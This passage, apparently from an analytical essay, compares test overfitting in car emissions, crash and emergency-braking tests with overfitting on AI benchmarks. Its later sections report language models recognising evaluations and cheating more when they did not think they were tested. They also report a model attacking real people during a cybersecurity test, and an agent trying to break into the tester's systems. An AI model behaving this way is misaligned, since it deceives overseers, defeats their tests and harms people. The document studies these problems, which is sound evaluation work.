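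Car A emitted at least 30 times as much per kilometre on the road as in the laboratory. The researchers started the road tests with warm engines, which should have produced lower emissions than the laboratory test with its cold start, so a cold engine could not explain the difference. Car C met the limit on four of the five routes, so the road conditions did not make compliance impossible. Car B also met the limit while cruising at 120 km/h on level ground during the long drive, so its equipment could work outside the laboratory.

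These measurements showed a large gap between emissions in the test and on the road, but they did not prove intent, because a badly calibrated engine could have produced similar numbers. Thompson and colleagues confined their conclusions to the three cars. Another 16 months passed before the EPA formally accused Volkswagen in September 2015. The evidence of intent is in the software, which contains curves that trace official test cycles and have no plausible use except to detect them.

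### Fuel figures and the fixed cycle

A manufacturer can also lower its official fuel consumption figures legally, by designing the car around the test cycle. An engine that switches off when the car stands still saves a lot of fuel in a test with many stops and almost none on an open motorway. Engineers can also choose gear ratios that suit the speeds in the test. Each measure may save some fuel on the road, but less than the official figure suggests.

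For years, ICCT has compared official fuel consumption with what drivers report to track the effect of carmakers knowing the test. Under the EU's old laboratory cycle, the gap kept widening and reached 38%, according to Automotive World's *Europe's growing fuel economy chasm*.

Not all of this gap came from optimising for the test. Drivers use air conditioning and carry luggage, which the test left out. If these habits add a fixed amount of carbon dioxide per kilometre, the percentage gap grows as official emissions fall. An extra 15 grams per kilometre, for example, is 10% of an official value of 150 grams and 12.5% of an official value of 120. But a gap of 38% at 120 grams is an extra 46 grams, so drivers' habits would have had to change a great deal to explain it.

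In 2017 the EU began replacing the old cycle with the WLTP, which was designed to be closer to real driving. The gap was only 8% among cars from 2018, but ICCT (2024) found that it grew again, to 14.1% among cars from 2022. ICCT used consumption data that German drivers had entered on a website for more than 160,000 cars (Russel, 2024, *CO2 emissions from cars in the EU 14% higher than manufacturers claim*).

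People who record their fuel use may not be typical drivers. The European Commission studied 600,000 cars and found larger gaps, 24% for petrol and 18% for diesel, according to Auto Express' *Real-world car emissions and fuel economy are 20% worse than advertised figures*. The size of the gap therefore depends on whose cars the researchers measure. ICCT's trend is more reliable than its figure for the size of the gap, because the method and the website stayed the same.

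One would expect the rise from 8% to 14% if engineers were learning a new test, but the initial 8% gap may also have been artificially small. The EU based its later targets on values from the first years of the WLTP, which gave carmakers a reason not to report the lowest possible figures at first.

Plug-in hybrids show a different fault, which would exist even if no carmaker tuned its cars to the test. According to the Commission's study, they emit about three and a half times their official CO2 value, which depends on an assumption about how often people drive on electricity. Suppose a car emits 150 grams per kilometre on petrol and nothing on battery power. If the rule assumes 80% electric driving, the official value is 30 grams. If owners drive only 30% on electricity, the real value is 105 grams, 3.5 times as high. A more careful laboratory test would not close this gap, because the error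 is in the assumed mix of situations. The EU responded by revising the assumption from 2025.

### When the route was no longer fixed

For nitrogen oxides, the EU also added a test on public roads. ICCT (2014) had already collected measurements from 97 trips by 15 diesel cars, most of them supplied by members of the group preparing the new rules. After the Volkswagen scandal, the British, French and German governments tested almost 150 diesel models on the road. About 90% exceeded the limit they had met in the laboratory, and average emissions were more than six times the limit, according to a University of Michigan article. Many of the manufacturers did not deny reducing their emission controls, but argued that the law allowed it, for instance to protect the engine.

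Since 2017, new models have had to pass the road test as well as the laboratory test. Portable instruments measure the exhaust in towns, on country roads and on motorways. The rules limit the temperature, altitude and style of driving but do not prescribe a speed for each second, so a stored time-distance curve is of little use. At first, the law allowed cars to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides in this test. This was still about a third of the average that the three governments had measured.

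Diesel cars approved under these rules have generally emitted much less nitrogen oxide in traffic than their predecessors. The open route can't be credited with the whole reduction, because manufacturers also faced fines, closer inspection of their software and pressure to fit better equipment. Carbon dioxide offers a comparison, since the EU still determines it in the laboratory. After one fixed cycle replaced another, the gap between laboratory and road emissions shrank and then began to grow again. The comparison is imperfect because driving habits strongly affect fuel use, whereas the excess nitrogen oxides came mostly from how manufacturers had set up the engine.

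Since 2021, new cars in the EU have also had to record their fuel use on the road. According to the European Environment Agency, the Commission must monitor these records to check whether the laboratory values remain representative. This check does not rely on a test that manufacturers could prepare for, although they still supply the meters.

### The untested side of the car

Crash tests allow a cleaner comparison because testers can change one feature and keep everything else the same. In 2012 IIHS introduced the small overlap test, in which a car hits a rigid barrier at 40 mph with only the outer quarter of its front, always on the driver's side. Such a crash largely bypasses the main structure that absorbs the impact. Within four years, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 models, and nearly three-quarters of these then earned a good rating.

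For IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016), engineers crash-tested seven small SUVs with good ratings after moving the barrier to the passenger's side. They looked especially at intrusion, or how far the crash pushes the structure into the cabin.

| Model | Driver's side | Passenger's side | What happened on the passenger's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyundai Tucson (2016) | Good | Good | Slightly weaker structure |
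| Buick Encore (2015) | Good | Acceptable | Same structural performance, but the dummy's head slid between two airbags |
| Honda CR-V (2015) | Good | Acceptable | Slightly more intrusion |
| Mazda CX-5 (2015) | Good | Acceptable | Substantially more intrusion |
| Nissan Rogue (2014) | Good | Marginal | 25 cm more intrusion; the door's hinge pillar tore off |
| Subaru Forester (2014) | Good | Marginal | Substantially more intrusion |
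| Toyota RAV4 (2015) | Good | Poor | 33 cm more intrusion; the door opened |

When engineers removed the bumper covers, only the RAV4 and the Rogue looked different on the two sides. The Forester and the CX-5 looked symmetrical, but IIHS suspected that their makers had used stronger or thicker material only on the driver's side, a difference an inspector would have missed without a crash test.

Some asymmetry is normal because the supports for the steering wheel and pedals stiffen the driver's side. IIHS attributed the small differences in the Tucson and the CR-V partly to this and possibly to chance, but neither explains a difference of 33 cm. IIHS also ran its older moderate overlap test, in which 40% of the car's width hits the barrier, and the RAV4 and the CR-V did about equally well on both sides. Countries where people drive on the left already used that test with the barrier on the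 other side, so a carmaker selling worldwide had to protect both sides. But only IIHS ran the small overlap test, and it placed the barrier only on the left.

This is strong evidence that manufacturers built to the test, but not that they deceived anyone. IIHS itself had encouraged them to strengthen the driver's side first if that let them improve more models quickly. Every car on the road has a driver, and many have no front passenger. Still, more than 1,600 front passengers died in frontal crashes in the United States in 2014, and buyers could not tell from a good rating that the passenger was less well protected.

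IIHS began rating the passenger's side in 2017 and made a good or acceptable result a condition of its highest award. *10 Cars Pass IIHS' New Passenger-Side Crash Test* reports that 10 of the 13 midsize cars in the first group earned a good rating. In April 2018, five of seven small SUVs were rated good and the Ford Escape was rated poor, according to Automotive Fleet's *IIHS Crash-Tests Compact SUVs for Passenger Safety* (2018). By 2023, virtually every vehicle IIHS tested was rated good on both sides.

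The early figures probably overstate how fast the industry improved, because they compare different models. Manufacturers could also submit their own test data for cars they expected to do well, subject to occasional IIHS audits, as The Auto Channel's *IIHS Crash Ratings Mid-size Cars* (2017) describes. But the later results leave little doubt that carmakers could protect passengers once somebody measured how well they did so.

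### Emergency braking outside the rated conditions

Automatic emergency braking is closer to automated driving, because the car must recognise what is ahead before it can respond. In IIHS's standard pedestrian test, the dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) drove three 2023 SUVs at 40 km/h towards a crossing dummy at night, testing four outfits for the dummy under three levels of street lighting.

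The Subaru Forester hit the dummy in one of 53 runs. The Honda CR-V hit it in 84% of its runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%. According to Carrier Management (2025), IIHS had given the Forester its top night rating and the CR-V its second-highest, while the CX-5 had no night rating.

The collision rates alone are weak evidence of overfitting. The CR-V also failed to slow for a dummy in plain black when it used low beams on an unlit road, so darkness was a problem whatever the dummy wore. The CX-5's results better separate the effect of clothing from that of darkness.

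| Dummy's clothing | CX-5's average speed reduction, no street lighting | With 10 lux | With 20 lux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 30% | 31% | 84% |
| Black with a reflective jacket | 53% | 58% | 62% |
| Black with reflective strips on limbs and joints | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Under the brightest lighting, the car slowed by an average of 84% for the dummy in black, which corresponds to an impact at about 6 km/h. With strips on the same clothes, it hit the dummy at 40 km/h without braking. The strips mark the moving joints and help human drivers recognise a person. Kidd and Spivey suggested that the system may have detected separate pieces instead of a human form.

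They also warned that the strict requirements for standard dummies may encourage developers to design their software too narrowly. The results fit this explanation, but it remains a hypothesis because nobody outside the companies knows what data the software was trained on. A system trained only on ordinary pedestrians might fail in the same way, because few of them wear such strips. The Forester's results show at least that equipment already on sale could do the task.

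Speed is another condition that ratings leave out. The 2024 models that avoided every collision at up to 35 mph in AAA's tests avoided none at 55 mph, as CollisionWeek's *AAA Research Shows 100% of 2024 Model Vehicles with AEB Avoided Forwards* (2024) reports. Longer braking distances account for much of this. Three of four cars crashed at intersections in the November 2026 tests that Automotive Fleet reported. Intersections matter a great deal for safety. AAA calculated that side impacts and left turns across oncoming traffic caused 39% of deaths in a broad class of two-vehicle crashes from 2016 to 2020.

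Tests can also leave out whole types of vehicle. IIHS (2026) first rated the emergency braking of cargo vans and heavy-duty pickups in October 2026, and marginal and poor results were common. At least one vehicle did well in each test, including the Mercedes-Benz Sprinter for braking behind other vehicles and two electric delivery vans for braking for pedestrians. Heavy vehicles are harder to stop, and many federal standards for cars do not apply to them, so the earlier lack of ratings is only one possible reason for the weak results.

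### Better ratings and fewer deaths

The tests still have some value. IIHS has several times compared its crash ratings with deaths on American roads, and found that drivers of well-rated vehicles were less likely to die.

| IIHS test | Crashes in the comparison | Driver's risk of death, good rating compared with poor |
|---|---|---|
| Original side test | Impacts on the left side | 70% lower |
| Original moderate overlap test | Head-on crashes with a similar vehicle | 46% lower |
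| Driver-side small overlap test | All frontal crashes | 12% lower |

The first figure comes from IIHS, and the other two from IIHS-HLDI's *About our tests*. The small overlap figure looks modest because crash databases do not identify small overlap crashes, so the researchers had to include every kind of frontal crash. When the test began, small overlap crashes made up about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured drivers of cars with good moderate overlap ratings. If the whole benefit came from small overlap crashes, the risk of death in them would have fallen by nearly half.

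IIHS has an interest in showing that its ratings work, and well-rated cars may be safer for other reasons. A manufacturer that strengthens the front of a car may also fit better brakes. The small overlap study adjusted for vehicle type, vehicle weight and driver characteristics, but could not adjust for everything. Even so, the pattern across three tests is hard to explain if carmakers had only learned to score well.

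IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) reports that, compared with a poor rating, a marginal rating was associated with a 5% lower risk of death, an acceptable rating with 11% and a good rating with 12%. Most of the measurable benefit therefore came before the step from acceptable to good. The final improvements may have raised the score more than they protected drivers, but a difference of one percentage point could equally be due to chance.

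The study covered only drivers, because the front passenger seat is often empty. The test quite possibly saved drivers' lives in the same years that passenger protection lagged. Crash tests also have an advantage over scenario tests, because a stronger structure will usually help in any similar crash, whether the car hits a laboratory barrier or a tree, while software that brakes for a dummy may not brake for a person.

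### What carries over to automated driving

There appears to be no documented case of overfitting under UN Regulation No. 157. This is weak evidence that overfitting has not occurred, because few approved cars have been on the road, authorities do not normally publish their test results, and no outside group is known to have tested these systems the way the West Virginia researchers tested diesels.

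The passenger-side case is probably the best guide to what an authority should expect. It required only that the test always take place on the same side, not deceit or unusual ingenuity. Under No. 157, the equivalent would be a feature, such as the dummy's appearance, that stays the same while the authority varies speeds and gaps. The regulation's general duties let the authority object to a weakness that no listed test covers, a power IIHS lacked.

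An automated vehicle could recognise a test more easily than Volkswagen's cars did. Volkswagen's software relied on time, distance, temperature and steering-wheel angle, whereas an automated vehicle has cameras, a map and its own position. No. 157 allows engineers to alter map data to make a system switch on at the test track, so the vehicle may have a record of where the track is. Contag and colleagues named autonomous driving as a field in which regulators will struggle to check complex software. They could find Volkswagen's device because it was a block of logic with readable conditions, but a neural network that learned to behave differently on a test track might contain no such block.

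Developers of automated vehicles have less incentive to cheat than carmakers had in emissions tests, because investigators can trace a collision to the vehicle that caused it, which nobody can do for a case of asthma caused by exhaust. A developer still has something to gain from a vehicle that drives more cautiously on the test track than in traffic.

Outsiders would also find a gap harder to measure. A diesel car emits nitrogen oxides whenever its engine is running, so a few hours of driving with three cars were enough to reveal a discrepancy of 15 to 35 times. Serious crashes are so rare that researchers running a similar project would learn almost nothing from them. They would have to count more frequent events, such as hard braking or short following distances, and then show that these predict crashes.

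Bosch's part in the emissions cases is also relevant to automated driving, because several carmakers may buy their driving software from one supplier. If one brand's vehicle fails a test when the dummy wears reflective strips, the authority has reason to repeat the test on every other brand that uses the same software.

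## Known test sets in driving software and general AI

Approval authorities do not normally publish how an automated vehicle performed in their tests, so outsiders can't check whether its results carry over to new situations. Researchers who develop driving software publish their scores on shared test sets, called benchmarks, and other researchers can then run the same software on new scenarios and measure how far the scores fall. Developers of general AI, such as the language models behind chatbots, have more experience with public benchmarks, including cases where the test questions ended up in the training data or the system detected that it was being tested. The driving programs described here are research prototypes, so their results show how a known test set can mislead but do not measure the safety of approved cars on the road.

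### How three driving benchmarks score a planner

A planner is the part of a driving system that chooses the vehicle's path and speed. Researchers often test planners on nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives in Boston and Singapore. The planner predicts where the car will be over the next three seconds, and the main score is the L2 error, the straight-line distance between the predicted position and the position the human driver reached. If the prediction is off by 0.2 metres after one second, 0.6 after two and 1.3 after three, the average error is 0.7 metres. Researchers also count how often the predicted path would have hit something.

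This is an open-loop test, meaning the planner's output never moves the car, so a small steering error cannot grow into a large one as it could on the road. The L2 error also ignores direction. Being a metre too far forward is usually harmless, while being a metre too far to the side can mean hitting a parked van.

The nuPlan benchmark adds closed-loop tests, in which a simulation starts from a recorded situation and the planner's decisions move the simulated car. The score is a weighted average of progress, time to collision, compliance with the speed limit and comfort, with weights of 5, 5, 4 and 2. A car that does everything right but covers only 80% of the expected distance scores

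(5 × 0.8 + 5 + 4 + 2) / 16 = 0.94

The benchmark then multiplies this average by factors for serious errors. If the car causes a collision with another vehicle, the factor is zero, which makes the score zero.

CARLA is an open-source simulator that produces its images with a game engine. Researchers test a planner on routes with scripted events, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road. The usual driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction. Hitting another vehicle multiplies the score by 0.6 and running a red light by 0.7, so a car that does both and still finishes the route scores 42. Many studies also report a success rate, the share of routes that the car finishes without such infractions.

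### Good scores without looking at the road

Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* that a planner could score well on nuScenes without camera images or laser measurements. Their simple neural network received only the car's past path, its speed and similar data. It performed about as well as planners that processed images, and reduced the average L2 error by about 20%.

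A rough calculation shows why this is possible. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h and a program predicts that it will hold that speed. If the driver eases off and the car slows by 0.3 m/s², the prediction is wrong by 0.15 metres after one second, 0.6 after two and 1.35 after three, an average of 0.7 metres. If the driver instead brakes at 6 m/s² for a child, the prediction is wrong by about 26 metres after three seconds. But if only one recorded moment in 10,000 contains such braking, the braking adds little more than a millimetre to the average error.

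More elaborate planners used the same shortcut. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, studied planners that receive camera images and the car's "ego status", which includes its speed. These planners relied mainly on the ego status and made too little use of the images. Li and colleagues blamed the relatively simple driving in nuScenes and metrics that did not fully capture a plan's quality. They proposed an additional metric that checks whether the planned path stays on the road.

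*Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) estimates that about 75% of nuScenes is simple driving straight ahead. It also reports that the L2 error of VAD, a well-known planner, rose by more than 800% when the car's speed was replaced with zero. The paper promotes a competing planner, and a false speed would disturb most systems, but one that made good use of its cameras should have coped better.

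Closed-loop tests exposed the weakness more directly. *LaWanle* (2026) cites an experiment that confronted VAD and another planner, UniAD, with a stopped, oncoming or crossing vehicle in scenarios modelled on Euro NCAP's. VAD collided in 93% of the runs and UniAD in 89%. These situations are harder than everyday driving, so overfitting cannot explain the whole difference, but nobody could have predicted these collision rates from the L2 error.

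New recordings from the same streets, scored in the same way, would not have solved this problem, because assuming a constant speed would have worked on them too. The gap came mainly from the mismatch between the benchmark and the road, not from luck with particular recordings.

### Planners in rare situations

A planner can do well by handling only ordinary traffic, even in a closed-loop test, where its mistakes affect what happens next. *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024) introduced *interPlan*, a benchmark that modifies nuPlan scenes to create rarer situations. It has 80 scenarios, ten for each of eight types, including construction zones, accidents, jaywalking pedestrians and parked vehicles that the car can pass only by using the oncoming lane. The researchers tested existing planners without training them on the new scenarios, and neither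 the rule-based nor the learned planners could drive through them safely.

Some of these planners strictly follow the centre of their lane. This usually works in ordinary traffic and keeps the car away from kerbs and oncoming vehicles, but it means the planner cannot even attempt to drive around a parked van.

Hard tests can also be faulty. The researchers compared their benchmark with 51 scenarios mined from nuPlan's validation data. Thirteen of those began with the car in an unsafe position, and seven contained noisy data about surrounding objects. A planner may fail such a test without having done anything wrong, and tuning the planner to pass may make it worse.

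*World Models as Adversaries* (2026) describes a harder version of the test that concentrates on rare, dangerous situations from which a planner can still recover. Its scenarios come from interPlan's settings, which let users change the traffic density, destination or behaviour of other vehicles in a recorded scene. These settings make the test easy to extend, but a developer could also use them to generate thousands of practice scenarios. A high score would then mean less unless the developer disclosed what the planner had trained on.

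### Changing one thing at a time

CARLA benchmarks typically test planners on the same kinds of scenario they trained on. In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) measured the effect of this overlap on seven planners that had learned from data, using 100 pairs of short routes. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains a standard CARLA scenario and the other changes a single feature of it, for example by replacing a pedestrian with an animal.

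| Planner | Success rate, familiar scenarios | Success rate, changed scenarios | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% | 32% |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% | 31% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% | 20% |
| Orion | 52.0% | 46.0% | 12% |
| TCP | 39.1% | 31.4% | 20% |
| UniAD | 36.3% | 27.6% | 24% |

On average, the success rate fell by 22.8%. The three weakest planners stayed in the same order, but the top four changed places, and the spread between them shrank from 14 points to 6. Their new order could be partly due to chance, because there were only 100 changed routes. Still, a buyer who chose PlanT 2.0 for its clear lead in the familiar scenarios would have found that the lead disappeared in the changed ones.

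Because each pair differs in only one feature, the experiment also shows which features the planners relied on. At roadworks, PlanT 2.0 scored 100 out of 100 on a combined measure of driving score and success rate. When the researchers removed the traffic cones and left the large warning sign, it scored zero, even though the simulator gave it the exact position of every object. TransFuser++ depended on the sign instead, and its score fell from 33 to zero without it. Each planner had learned to change lanes in response to something that usually accompanies roadworks, not because its lane was blocked.

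A tester who varied only speeds and distances would never have found this, because the cones would have been in every test. Varying the speeds and gaps of a cut-in under UN Regulation No. 157 has the same limit.

The planners did worst when a changed scenario required unfamiliar behaviour. In such cases, the combined measure for the four best planners fell by an average of 54%. When pedestrians were walking along the lane, SimLingo collided in 87% of the runs. This planner also describes its decisions in words, and in these runs it often reported a car or cyclist that was not there. When the road was completely blocked, planners tended to drive on as usual instead of stopping.

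The planners did much better when they only had to slow down for something unfamiliar ahead, with an average drop of 7%. Overfitting to the familiar scenarios was therefore far from total. They had learned something general about braking, but much less about when to leave the lane or wait.

Some changed scenarios may simply be harder than the originals. Gerstenecker and colleagues used a rule-based program to check that the routes were solvable, and it succeeded on 95% of the changed ones. But they had extended the program to handle the new scenarios, and it received perfect information from the simulator, so its result doesn't show that the changed and original routes are equally hard for a planner using cameras. The researchers also limit their conclusions to simulation because CARLA's images are only partly realistic.

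*PlanT 2.0* (2025), an earlier paper by the same researchers, supports the explanation that the training data was too narrow. It reports that CARLA's scenarios and the demonstrations planners learn from vary too little. When the researchers left the test town out of the training data, the planner's performance dropped sharply.

### What happened when researchers rebuilt old tests

Researchers in general AI have sometimes repeated a famous test with new questions. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) did this for ImageNet, a test in which a program names the main object in a photograph. Developers had been trying to improve their results on the same images for years. The researchers collected 10,000 new photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and ran existing programs on them.

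Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new photographs, but programs that did better on the old photographs generally also did better on the new ones. Each point gained on the old test corresponded to slightly more than a point on the new one. If developers had mainly been fitting their programs to the old photographs, the later gains should have been smaller on the new ones.

The drop was also a poor measure of overfitting. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found that the way the researchers had selected the new photographs made them harder than the old ones. Correcting for this reduced the unexplained drop from about 11.7 points to 3.6. If a manufacturer's pass rate falls when an authority writes new scenarios, the authority should therefore first check whether the new scenarios are harder.

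Language models can overfit to a published test more directly, because they learn from huge amounts of web text that may include its questions and answers. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, wrote more than 1,000 new problems, called GSM1k, to match a popular public set of school mathematics problems, GSM8k. Accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems, and several families of models did consistently worse. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop.

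The researchers also measured how readily each model could generate the text of the old problems. Models that did so more readily tended to have larger drops, which suggests they had partly memorised the test. The link was moderate, so memorisation probably was not the only cause. The overfitted models could still solve many of the new problems, so they had also learned some mathematics in training.

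### Private versions and worn-out questions

A developer can also gain from testing many versions in private and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found this on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by having users vote between two anonymous answers. Meta had tested 27 private versions before releasing its Llama 4 models. The best score in such a group is partly luck, as with the 100 equally good versions of driving software described earlier.

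Large companies also received more of the site's data, because their models took part in more comparisons. Singh and colleagues estimated that even limited extra data could improve a model's results on similar questions by up to 112% in relative terms. The site's operators disputed the findings. Even so, an outsider needs to know how many versions the developer tried and what test data it had to interpret a top score.

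Some benchmarks become too unreliable to use. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real programming problems from open-source projects, and a model solves one if its repair passes a set of automated checks. In February 2026, OpenAI explained why it had stopped reporting results on it. OpenAI examined 138 problems that its models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had checks that rejected correct repairs. Some checks required details that were not in the problem description.

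That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so a programmer who repaired everything correctly might score only 84%. OpenAI also found that leading models could reproduce some of the original repairs or details of the problem descriptions from memory. The two faults make each other worse, because when a check requires something the description omits, a model that remembers the original repair has an advantage over one that solves the problem from scratch.

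A scenario catalogue could go wrong in the same way. If a listed test required the wrong braking distance, an honest manufacturer would fail it or ask for a correction, while one that had tuned its software to the test would pass.

### Two models with similar scores and a gap of 17 points

A comparison from November 2026 shows how hard it is to diagnose overfitting from outside. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index. It also gives models tasks from its own work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and staff grade the results by hand. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied at the top of the index, but on the work tasks Fable averaged about 82% and Astra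 65%.

One would expect this if Astra's developers had optimised more heavily for the benchmarks in the index. Developers can train for well-known benchmarks, whereas Epoch's tasks are closer to everyday work and harder to grade automatically. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives training to the benchmark as one reason scores and practical usefulness diverge.

They also give reasons unrelated to overfitting. Benchmarks often contain only tasks that are easy to grade, and often measure progress against earlier AI systems instead of people. A model may therefore score highly in mathematics without overfitting and still produce a cluttered chart.

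Models with similar index scores can also have different strengths. Lee compared the two models' predecessors, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Fable 5.1 scored 164. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but scored 164 in software engineering to Fable 5.1's 167. Any test that weighted one skill more heavily than the index does would separate two such models, even if neither had overfitted.

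The predecessors also tied at 65% on Epoch's work tasks in October. If OpenAI's training methods had inflated its benchmark scores all along, a gap should probably have appeared then too. The number of tasks is also small. The October tests covered five categories, and if the average weights them equally, a 40-point lead in each of two categories would produce a 16-point difference overall.

Another set of work tasks gave a different ranking. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields including law, finance and chip design, although they considered it weak at software engineering. The 17-point gap may therefore be due more to which tasks Epoch chose than to how Astra's developers trained it.

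Writing new questions in the style of the index's benchmarks would be a better test of the overfitting explanation. If Astra's scores fell much more than Fable's on these questions, that would suggest overfitting. If neither model's scores fell, the gap would have to come from the difference between benchmark questions and Epoch's work.

### When a model recognises a test

Nobody has documented an automated vehicle that learned to recognise a test track, but language models often recognise tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) examines models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 that in 96% of cases considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model acts as its developers intend. The accompanying technical report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill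 and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), finds that many of the properties that make it possible to oversee models are weakening, some faster than expected.

Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to recognising them nearly as often as American models.

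When a model recognises a test, the result is misleading only if the model behaves differently because of it. Anthropic's own analysis suggests that this sometimes happens. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the company found signs in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice, compared with 36% for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. The post criticises Anthropic for saying little about whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, which readers need to know to interpret the audit.

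In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that it could complete by cheating. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a sentence stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice describes the findings as very tentative, and the comparison used a single task.

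*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a larger study at OpenAI, compared how six models acted in safety tests and in similar decisions during real use. The gap was in the other direction, with all six doing worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for had a large effect. Naming the wrong purpose shifted the results in the opposite direction from naming the right one.

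The two results are easier to reconcile than they seem, because the sentence in peralice's experiment also revealed what the benchmark measured. But they mean that an assessor can't allow for test recognition by subtracting a few points from every score. A model may do better than in real use if it guesses the test's purpose correctly, and worse if it guesses wrongly.

A model can also mistake real life for a test. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at AISI, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that, when the situation was recreated in simulation, the model often concluded on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Its stated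 belief that it was in a simulation therefore does not reliably explain its actions.

### Vehicle approval and AI evaluation compared

Type approval gives assessors several advantages that people who test general AI often lack.

| | Automated vehicles | General AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on use | The manufacturer declares an ODD, and the vehicle must detect when it is leaving it | Users can ask for almost anything, in any combination |
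| Parameters | Speeds, gaps and braking rates | Mostly wording, context and available tools, which have no natural scale |
| Independent approval | An authority must approve the design before sale | Outside assessment often depends on the developer's consent |
| Leakage into training data | Standard dummies and published scenarios can enter the data | Published questions and answers spread across the web, where developers collect text |
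| Monitoring after release | Manufacturers must report certain events, and collisions leave physical evidence | Developers can study many interactions, but much of the harm happens out of their sight |

The ODD gives assessors a defined set of conditions against which to judge a catalogue's coverage. For valet parking, they can list most of the things that might be in the car's way. A language model, by contrast, may write a poem in one conversation and run commands on a company's server in the next. Its developer can forbid some uses, but there is no complete list of the others, so assessors can't calculate what share of them a test set covers.

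An assessor can estimate how a car will brake between two tested values of a measurable parameter. Requests to a language model have no such scale, and a small change of wording can change the answer. But driving software has this advantage mainly in tests of motion. Removing the cones from a roadworks can't be measured on such a scale either, and it reduced one driving planner's score from 100 to zero. As neural networks make up more of a vehicle's software, testing it becomes more like testing a language model.

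Vehicle approval authorities and outside assessors of general AI differ more clearly in legal power. An approval authority can refuse permission to sell a vehicle if the manufacturer's evidence is unconvincing. In November 2026 OpenAI began admitting outside assessors to its offices under agreed rules. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well the company's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception. As in a type-approval audit, the assessors examine the tests themselves and not only the scores. They also plan to inform the public in more detail than vehicle authorities usually do. But Transluce had to negotiate its access, and the arrangement gives it no power to keep a product off the market.

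Leakage is hard to prevent in both fields. Fail2Drive's rules forbid training on its scenarios, but its code and data are public, so compliance depends largely on developers' honesty. Gerstenecker and colleagues also accept that a planner may build on a large model whose training data included similar objects, because tracing everything in that data is impractical. A vehicle authority likewise cannot easily check whether a system was trained on footage of the standard pedestrian dummy.

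General AI is in one way easier to monitor than driving software. Serious crashes are so rare that a carmaker may need years to discover that its vehicles do worse on the road than in tests. Hsu and Arnesen could compare tests with real use directly because OpenAI's models make many relevant decisions in a short time, and the company has started to track the gap. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines such monitoring with fixed tests and with audits in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, and acknowledges that each method has weaknesses. However, harm from general AI can be harder to detect than a collision, since a user who follows bad medical advice may never report it.

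AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves, can interfere with their own tests. A car can behave differently because it is on a test track, but it can't rewrite the assessor's measurements. AISI describes a cybersecurity test that was impossible to solve because of a configuration error. The model repeatedly tried to cheat, and ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's test systems.

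### What passing AI safety tests can support

Suppose a developer gives an AI agent 3,000 tasks in which it could do something dangerous, such as deleting a customer's files, and it never does. By the rule of three, the failure rate in tasks of this kind is probably below one in 1,000. This is useful evidence if the developer did not train the agent on the tasks and they resemble those in real use. The developer can also repeat the tasks after each update to check whether the agent has become worse.

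Test recognition weakens the result. Suppose, as a worst case, that the model recognises a share w of the tests and always behaves well in those. Only the remaining tests provide information about its behaviour in real use, so the upper bound for n tests without a failure is

p ≈ 3 / (n × (1 − w))

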